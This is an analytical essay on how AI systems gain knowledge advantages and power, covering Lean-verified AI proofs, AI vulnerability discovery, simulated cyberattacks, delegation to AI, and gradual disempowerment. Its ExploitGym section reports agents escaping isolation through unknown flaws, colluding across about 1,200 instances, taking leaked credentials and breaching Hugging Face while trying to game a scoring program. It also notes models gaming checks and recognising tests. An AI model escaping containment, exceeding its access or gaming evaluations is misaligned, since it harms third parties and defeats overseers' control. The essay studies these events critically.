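The mathematicians NPR interviewed generally believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to gain any understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, though he thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians.

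Their complaint is partly practical. Engineers already use the equations successfully, and knowing that an artificial flow can blow up won't help them design a wing. Buckmaster expects deeper insight into the equations to lead to better models of turbulence and lift, but that insight has to come from the ideas in a proof.

Terence Tao, another Fields Medallist, uses the term "proof digestion" for the work that remains after a proof has been checked, which is to identify its main ideas, simplify them and connect them to other problems. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he argues that AI can go efficiently from hypothesis to result, but that people then miss much of what they would normally learn on the way. He suggests building libraries of rough machine proofs for people to refine. In an October lecture reported by The Indian Express, he warned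 that solving famous problems too quickly could discourage people from exploring other approaches to them.

### What Lean does and does not certify

In Lean, a mathematical statement acts as a specification, and a proof is a program that meets it. Lean's kernel checks that every step follows the rules of logic. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means.

In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) set out four conditions for trusting a large proof. The formal statement must match the original problem, the code must compile without errors, the theorem it proves must be exactly the formal statement, and the proof must be valid. Several independent checkers confirmed the last condition in this case.

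Independent checkers are useful because the kernel might have a bug. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that someone could exploit such a bug to get invalid reasoning accepted. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the checkers examined an inert copy of the proof in November, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. These precautions make sense when an AI system writes the code, because training may have rewarded it for passing checks by any means.

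A paper can be wrong even if Lean accepts the code published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, whereas the expression itself equals 1. Asked to put this proof into Lean, the model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and wrote a valid proof instead. Lean accepted the code, although the proof the model had been given was wrong.

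Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. At one step, the paper claims to control m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the Lean code needs m + 5 and so proves something weaker. At another, the Lean code has a different bound on the effects of pressure and a different argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues think such changes happen because a model revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards keeping the original reasoning.

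They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the evidence for the theorem is much stronger than the evidence for the paper's proof of it, and a mathematician who studies the paper can't assume that Lean has checked each step.

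Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. No program can therefore guarantee a faithful translation of every possible text, but this doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular paper.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more AI-generated manuscripts. The Indian Express reports that it withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one invalidated a construction that the other two used. Lean versions existed for 300 of the remaining 719 main results, or 42%. Readers have to find any errors in the other 419 without a Lean version, and Sundararajan objects to companies expecting researchers to do this unpaid.

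### A proof that OpenAI kept back

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and published the proofs of two. One extended a conjecture about rotating a needle in as little space as possible to any number of dimensions, and the other overturned a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof of the third, about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces.

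The Millennium problem asks for a proof that such a theory exists as consistent mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed only the existence part. According to its announcement, quoted by Woit (2026) in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model's written proof dates from 9 September and the finished Lean version from 16 October, so OpenAI had the proof for 47 days before announcing it. It then gave the details to five physicists, although a group of mathematicians it had set up to advise on releases called for immediate publication.

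On 10 November the physicists said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, but they withheld the written proof, which they said they did not "claim to fully understand", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Within hours, other groups were using AI agents to produce explanations from the code, according to Woit's (2026) *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. The physicists released the written proof later that month in response to what they called a good deal of controversy, according to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*.

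Woit, a mathematical physicist and a harsh critic of the announcement, also disputes that the result solves half of the Millennium problem. One way to prove that something exists is to construct a sequence of approximations and show that some of them converge to a limit. The official problem statement excludes such a proof unless it also establishes properties of the limit, such as the mass gap, and Woit says OpenAI's proof doesn't. Lean can't settle this objection, because people have to decide what the prize problem requires.

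Edward Witten, who helped write that statement, calls the result a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the AI system's advantage here came mainly from doing a huge amount of skilled work, rather than from having an idea that people couldn't have had.

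### A proof its own author doesn't fully understand

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved it. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. Reading the code at ten seconds a line would take more than 23 years of full-time work.

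Alpöge chose the approach, but he says Claude supplied key steps and "far outpaced me" near the end. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, he admits his own summary of Claude's parts might make no sense. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and said work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft explanation for other mathematicians.

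The same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup without any outside force. The table lists the status of the main claims as of late November.

| Claim | Computer check | Written explanation | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean proof accepted | 166 pages, with some different arguments from the Lean proof | Clay's review; it said in September that the problem had "apparently been settled" |
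| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Incomplete, because a data file is missing | 79 pages | Whether the proof is correct |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | Lean proof accepted | 1,147 pages | Whether it meets the prize definition; the mass gap |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof accepted by several checkers | Four-page note and an outside draft | A full explanation; Clay still listed the problem as unsolved |

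The Clay Mathematics Institute requires a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted, so it can't award a prize for any of them before late 2028.

### An enzyme outside mathematics

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. A research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, *The New York Times* reported. A laboratory can test whether an enzyme works, but the test can't show whether Claude worked out the enzyme's function or repeated what a scientist had told it. To find out how much new understanding came from Claude, someone would need to compare Claude's output with the group's findings and conversations. The Lean proofs are therefore much stronger evidence that AI systems have knowledge people lack.

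### How people catch up

Mathematicians can sometimes learn quickly from an AI's proof, as they did with one from May 2026. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found arrangements with at least about n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper. One of them, Will Sawin, later showed that δ could be 0.014.

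Those mathematicians had to understand the proof to check it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that by August, OpenAI was publishing Lean certificates with its results. The certificates make checking faster but remove one of the main reasons for experts to study a proof closely. People can ask a model to explain Lean code in English, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would have to check that translation too.

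Chess provides a more direct test of whether people can learn a machine's ideas. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for strategic concepts uncommon in human games. They kept only those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions. The experiment suggests that some of AlphaZero's advantage was knowledge people could acquire, although practice may explain some of the improvement and the selection left out ideas that were too hard to teach.

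Go players learned from machines on a much larger scale. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had changed little for decades, but rose after the program AlphaGo defeated a leading player in 2016. Players also tried more new moves, and those moves got better, so they weren't just memorising the machine's games. They still didn't catch up with the best programs. Go is unusually easy to learn from a machine, because a player can use a program to analyse any position and test the result in the next game.

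### Who gains the advantage

People can use a public theorem without understanding its proof. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on those results without reading Alpöge's code. The theorem is valuable, but because it is public, it gives nobody much power over anyone else.

A technique that people can learn helps whoever learns it first. A grandmaster who studies AlphaZero's ideas before her rivals may win more games until they study them too. If the program's owner publishes its games, the owner's knowledge advantage shrinks as players learn from them, even if the program keeps winning.

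A company that withholds a result keeps the advantage for itself. The 47-day delay over Yang–Mills probably mattered little, since physicists already trusted the theory, but a secret manufacturing process or a much faster algorithm could be worth a great deal. OpenAI also controls the unreleased models that produce such results. Its mathematics advisers have no say in how quickly it pursues new findings, according to NPR. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argues that only organisations able to spend on a similar scale could reproduce such results. Publishing a proof therefore doesn't remove OpenAI's lead in finding the next one.

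The AI systems gained very little. OpenAI chose the problems, isolated and monitored the agents, and decided what to release. A theorem about fluids gave the agents no money or access. An AI system could gain more influence if its owner depended on a result that only the system could explain or extend.

The economist Filipe Campante thinks this dependence may make human experts more valuable, because people will pay for someone who can tell whether a machine's answer is sound. He expects expertise to shift towards testing whether an answer works when nobody can follow the reasoning. Alpöge can already check a proof with Lean instead of trusting Claude. Medicine and materials science have nothing comparable, so someone who can't follow a model's reasoning in those fields has to run an experiment or accept the answer untested.

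## Knowledge of software flaws in tests and real incidents

Unlike a proof of a theorem about fluids, knowledge of a flaw in a widely used program may let an attacker read files, steal passwords or take over a machine. Security researchers call the flaw a zero-day if the program's developers don't yet know about it. Knowing about a zero-day can't leave an attacker worse off, because extra information never hurts the player who has it in a zero-sum game.

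### From discovery to patch

To use a flaw, an attacker has to find it and then work out how to exploit it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to turn the flaws it found into complete attacks. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

A finder who wants the flaw fixed tells the developers privately so that they can write a correction, called a patch. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), finders conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the developers finish one sooner. The grain trader loses her advantage once her news is out, but after a flaw is published, any attacker can read about it and use it against computers that don't yet have the patch.

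An attacker also needs only one flaw that nobody has fixed. Suppose he knows five flaws in a program, and the defenders, searching independently, have fixed half of all its flaws. The chance that at least one of his five still works is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If the defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws, the chance falls to 41%, and if they have fixed 99%, it falls to 5%. Defenders therefore need to fix nearly everything to be well protected. A company can hope to do this if it has a better search tool than the attackers and can run it before releasing the program. Success is much less likely for old software that volunteers maintain, or for equipment that nobody updates.

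### The flaws that Mythos Preview found

In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

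Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to its May figures, few of the high- and critical-severity flaws had reached the end of the process.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
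| Reported to the project's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Finding flaws had become easy, but people still had to reproduce each one, report it and write the patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes Anthropic's count of 97 patches for 1,596 reports of flaws of all severities in open-source projects. Businesses fixing their own code were faster, and patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a publicly available Claude model.

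The security writer Bruce Schneier finds these figures odd. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objects that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic expects people to trust it without seeing the details. Some details were later available in Anthropic's public ledger, which Garrity (2026) examined almost five months into the project in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings of all severities, but the ledger covered only 2,736. It marked 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard claimed 421 patches. Claude had also exaggerated the danger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

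Garrity, whose employer sells information about software flaws, also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the checked findings were real, because the ledger has more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. This is weak evidence, since most entries are still waiting for a fix and withdrawn and duplicate entries make up only 9% of the ledger. Even if only half of the 6,202 open-source flaws deserve the rating Mythos Preview gave them, that leaves about 3,100 serious flaws in software that much of the internet depends on.

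Anthropic therefore knew thousands of possible ways into other people's systems, which is an epistemic advantage over nearly everyone who uses a computer. This advantage won't last indefinitely, even if Anthropic tells nobody. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and attackers can rediscover flaws too. AISI estimated that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the leading models in cyber tests. If the same lag applies to Mythos Preview, attackers could download a comparable model between August and November 2026. Garrity checked around the start of that period, when about nine-tenths of the findings had not reached the maintainers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes Anthropic's plan to shift its help from finding flaws towards fixing them.

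### Attacks on simulated networks

Most serious attacks involve many steps, since an intruder who gets into one machine still has to reach the valuable ones. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether AI models can carry out such attacks. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (AISI, April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

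In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts, three more than the earlier version. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview. This gives some support to the sceptics in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), who point out that the two models match on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, Anthropic's lead over its rivals was small, though both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were far ahead of those from a year earlier.

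The simulation leaves out much of what protects a real company. The model starts with access to a small network that has no security staff or defensive tools, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps and shut the intruder out as soon as they did, only 0.95³², or 19%, of otherwise successful attacks would succeed, reducing 6 successes in 10 to about 1. The reduction could be smaller, since a careful model might choose steps that are harder to detect. AISI also gave each attempt a limited computing budget, and it expects the models would have done better with a larger one.

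AISI designed the network, so finishing the attack demonstrates skill and persistence but no knowledge that people lacked. Testers may be at a disadvantage in another way, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run.

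### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 agents running in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its public products use and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging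 Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the enormous transcripts, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says no unexplained removal affected its conclusions.

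The agents knew more than people did about certain software flaws, but they attacked Hugging Face because they misunderstood their own test. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks had already worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving them. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they got each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about that program. METR's understanding is that OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have simply submitted the answers.

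### Knowledge, numbers, speed and weak containment

The intrusion depended on knowledge that the defenders lacked. In June, agents had used another unknown flaw to take control of Artifactory. OpenAI discovered this on 5 July, blocked the flaw and told Artifactory's developer, JFrog. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different route. Patching a flaw removes the advantage it gives, but offers little protection against an opponent who can quickly find another.

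The agents also used public information. Anyone could have found the 14 credentials, but their owners had either not noticed the leak or not acted on it. In a later attack on OpenAI's own systems, on 19 July, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw. In both cases, the agents' advantage came from searching widely and acting on what they found.

The effect of the number of agents is harder to determine. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. But those milestones mostly concerned attempts to fool the scoring program. OpenAI attributes the main sequence of steps inside Hugging Face to a single agent, although agents shared credentials and methods throughout. Nobody has reported repeating the attack with one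 agent on a copy of the systems, which would test whether the attack required a group.

The attack's speed left the defenders little time. The agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, over a weekend. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the intrusion until 20 July, a week after it ended. A skilled human team with the same knowledge might have got as far, but would probably have taken longer, giving Hugging Face more chances to notice.

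OpenAI could have stopped the agents without understanding any of the new flaws. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same test, but the people on call advised that staff didn't need to stop it. Even after the discovery on 5 July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't realise how important the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these warnings. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which it designed with hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

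Weak containment therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as superior knowledge. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for restricting access. But OpenAI believed it had already restricted the agents' access, and the agents found gaps its engineers didn't know about. OpenAI now recommends several independent barriers, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to get past the others.

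Hugging Face ended the agents' access by fixing the two flaws in its data-processing system, rebuilding the affected machines and changing its credentials. It had trouble using commercial AI models to investigate because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Instead, it ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and reconstructed about 17,600 events. The spread of capable models makes an attacker's advantage easier to copy, but in this case it also helped the victim find out what had happened.

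## How people hand decisions to better-informed systems

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took access nobody had offered them. An AI system can also gain power because people let it decide, as the ministry of agriculture might let the grain trader set imports. People seldom need to give up their right to decide for this to happen, because they can use that right to approve whatever the system proposes.

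### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the company's top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions suggest.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior hires a subordinate to find a project. The projects look identical until someone studies them, and at least one is so bad that choosing at random is worse than doing nothing. Each party learns either everything or nothing about them. The superior picks her own favourite if she is informed and otherwise approves the subordinate's proposal.

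Suppose a superior has the formal right to make every decision, but she is informed with probability 0.2 and her subordinate with probability 0.9, independently. The subordinate's proposal prevails whenever he is informed and she isn't, which happens 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). She makes her own choice 20% of the time, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to act.

The result depends on an assumption about shared interests. Let α be the share of the best possible profit that the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. The model assumes that α is above zero, so she does better by approving an unexamined proposal than by rejecting it. If α is 0.8, she can expect 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.8, or about 78% of the best possible profit before the cost of her research, compared with 20% if she had no subordinate. Even if α is 0.1, she can expect 27%.

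If the subordinate's preferred project might do serious harm, his boss shouldn't approve it blindly. Aghion and Tirole point out that her veto is still useful if he can give her evidence she can verify, because she can withhold approval until he has ruled out the harmful project. The model also assumes that she knows α, whereas people who use an AI system have to estimate it, mostly from the system's past behaviour.

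### Why better advice gets less scrutiny

The superior chooses how much effort to put into studying the projects herself. If the best project is worth B and the subordinate is informed with probability e, her gain from being informed is

(1 − αe)B.

With α at 0.9, this gain is 0.55B if the subordinate is informed half the time, but only about 0.11B if he is informed 99% of the time. A sensible superior therefore checks less as her subordinate becomes better informed, which gives him still more real authority without any need for persuasion or deceit. Aghion and Tirole add that superiors also lose control this way when they are overloaded or must decide urgently.

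A subordinate may have a reason to keep his superior uninformed. Suppose he has information that would make her research easier, and let β be the share of his best outcome that he can expect from her favourite project. He gains by sharing the information only if β is greater than e, the probability that he is informed. If β is 0.6, a subordinate who is informed half the time would share it, but one who is informed 90% of the time would not, because he would usually get his way if she stayed uninformed. A subordinate whom the superior can't overrule does not have this reason for secrecy. The argument applies to an AI system only if the system has aims of its own and acts on them, which its owners may find hard to determine.

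### When people ought to defer

Philosophers have also asked when it is rational to accept an AI system's judgment. Lange builds on the work of Rico Hauswald, who holds that something can be an epistemic authority without having beliefs, so some AI systems could qualify.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that people should let a human authority's judgment replace their own reasons instead of weighing the two together. The case for treating AI systems the same way rests on their track records. Suppose a system diagnoses a condition correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 70% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree on 34% of patients, and the system is right in about 79% of those cases. The doctor's final diagnosis is right 70% of the time if she always overrules the system when they disagree, 80% if she overrules it in a random half of those cases, and 90% if she never does.

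Lange opposes such wholesale deference for three reasons. An authority may have missed something the user knows, and people may wrongly assume that a system with an excellent record has already taken it into account. People who trust a bad authority may also struggle to discover their mistake, especially if the system selects the information they see and shows no sign of uncertainty when it is wrong. Finally, a doctor who replaces her reasons with an unexplained answer no longer has reasons to build on.

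The first objection matters most when the doctor can tell which cases are exceptional. Suppose a patient gives her information the system lacks, and that information alone would make her 95% sure that the system's diagnosis is wrong. If the two diagnoses were equally likely beforehand, the odds are 19 to 9 in her favour, so she has a 68% chance of being right and should overrule the system.

Lange's own rule is to defer to a proven system unless the question lies outside the area where people have validated it, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has relevant evidence that the system probably didn't consider. Lange thinks few current systems would easily qualify for even this much deference.

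The rule is sensible, but people who follow it will still hand most decisions to a good enough system. They also need expertise to recognise the exceptions, and they may lose that expertise if they usually defer. Lange expects that looking for exceptions will keep them in practice, but offers no evidence for this. If AI systems outperform every human expert, the only comparably reliable source of disagreement may be another AI system. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues warn that human review of AI systems' work could become obsolete, and propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience.

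### What a person's judgment adds

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested people and AI systems with the same information. In the autumn of 2025, they chose 30 American technology ventures that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products. Language models and people read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which ventures would raise the most. Each model compared every pair of ventures twice, 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business-school training each ranked all 30.

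The table gives the correlation between each predicted ranking and the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Forecaster | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| All the managers combined | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |

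Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's made the prediction worse, and no pairing of a person with a model beat Gemini alone. Adding a second strong model appeared to help slightly, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

These combinations gave both rankings equal weight, so a weak forecaster's ranking can make the result less accurate than the stronger ranking alone. Even with ideal weights, a person's ranking should get a positive weight only if its correlation with the outcome exceeds the model's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the correlation between the two rankings. The investors' rankings had correlations of up to about 0.58 with those of the top models. Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcome. At a 0.58 correlation with Gemini's ranking, an investor's ranking would need a correlation with the outcome above 0.43 (0.58 × 0.74) to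 contribute anything. The best investor's was 0.45, just above that threshold.

The managers did much better at finding the biggest successes. The five ventures they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the actual top five. Many of the better models did about as well, while the best investor's choices raised 50% as much. With only 30 ventures, Gemini's lead over that investor in the overall ranking could be partly luck (p = 0.063).

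A larger limitation is that nobody in this experiment worked with an AI system. Csaszar and colleagues averaged separate rankings afterwards, so they couldn't test whether a manager who read a model's analysis would correct its mistakes. They cite other research in which using a language model changed how people thought about strategic problems without necessarily making their predictions more accurate. The summaries also removed the main advantage a manager might have in practice, knowledge that isn't in the file. Where people have no such knowledge, a company that gives them the final say may get worse decisions.

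### Personal decisions

People also ask AI systems to settle questions about their own lives, where accuracy is only part of what matters. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain, two of the four researchers, worked at Anthropic. The paper counts people as disempowered if they hold false beliefs, or if their judgments or actions don't fit their own values. Deferring to an AI or losing an unneeded skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't count by itself.

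Sharma and colleagues found that about one in 1,300 conversations with Claude had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. They found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 48,000 and 18,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send Claude's words unchanged. Some later regretted messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

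Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer that trains its models on such ratings could therefore encourage this kind of dependence without intending to. These conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be because different people were leaving feedback.

The figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice. The classifications are also approximate. In tests, more than 95% were within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels. More importantly for power, the study counts only delegations that may have gone wrong. A person who takes good advice from Claude every day would hardly appear in these figures, even though Claude might have real authority over much of that person's life.

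### Many sensible delegations

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society even if no AI system tries to seize it. In its account, people influence economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also simply because others need their work. About 60% of American national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

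If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed. Strikes would achieve little, and consumers would have less money to spend unless governments redistributed income. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that gained from the change could spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

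Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push people to hand decisions to AI systems. A firm that lets an AI system choose its suppliers and investments may act faster and more accurately than one whose managers review each choice, so cautious firms have to follow or shrink. In the milder outcome, people become richer while their share of economic influence falls. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities. Sharma and colleagues think that teams of people and AI systems would displace unaided people first. If those teams' work stopped reflecting their human members' values, people could start to lose control while they still had jobs.

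The speed of this process depends on how much human review slows a firm's growth. Suppose that half of an industry reviews its systems' decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other half doesn't and grows by 12%. After 40 years, the firms without review would have 67% of the industry. If the firms without review grew by 30% a year instead, they would have 84% after only ten years. Review could also pay for itself by preventing ruinous mistakes, and governments could require it of every firm so that careful firms didn't fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms would use their wealth to weaken such rules.

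Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and resist, and that major social conflict might begin before the most advanced systems arrived. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think that pressure from one part of society would undermine resistance in another. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a rougher course than they describe, but he doesn't show that the resistance would succeed.

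### Auditing and taking decisions back

People can't review millions of decisions one by one, but they can check a sample. If auditors examine a random 1% of decisions, the chance that their sample includes none of 1,000 harmful ones is about 1 in 23,000. But a single harmful decision, even a disastrous one, has a 99% chance of being left out. Auditors also have to recognise harm when they see it, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could follow AI work that is so fast and complex. Other AI systems could help with that. More fundamentally, auditors normally check whether each system is doing its job, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose influence even when every system is.

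*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a more optimistic reply on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that handing decisions to AI systems with the right aims could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. It argues that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake, and suggests that people might be able to deal with problems as they emerge.

For that, people would need to be able to take decisions back without too much difficulty. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which a superior lets a subordinate act without approval but can stop him later at some loss to herself, much as a legislature can impeach a president. She will intervene only when the harm from his action exceeds that loss.

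The cost of switching back to human decisions may rise over time. Suppose a hospital's scheduling system makes choices that lose the hospital $2 million. If the staff still know how to plan operations, switching back costs $1 million, so the hospital does it. If ten years have passed and those staff have left, switching back costs $5 million, so the hospital accepts the loss. If 1,000 hospitals accept the same loss, they lose $2 billion in total, although each has made a sensible choice and kept its formal right to switch the system off. Hospitals could limit this cost by regularly planning operations without the system, but they would have to pay for the practice and accept some worse schedules.

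## Evidence from human history and human intelligence

People have always had to deal with others who were cleverer or better informed. Sceptics about AI's power point out that the cleverest people rarely run countries, while people who worry about it point out that a few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire.

### Do the cleverest people rule?

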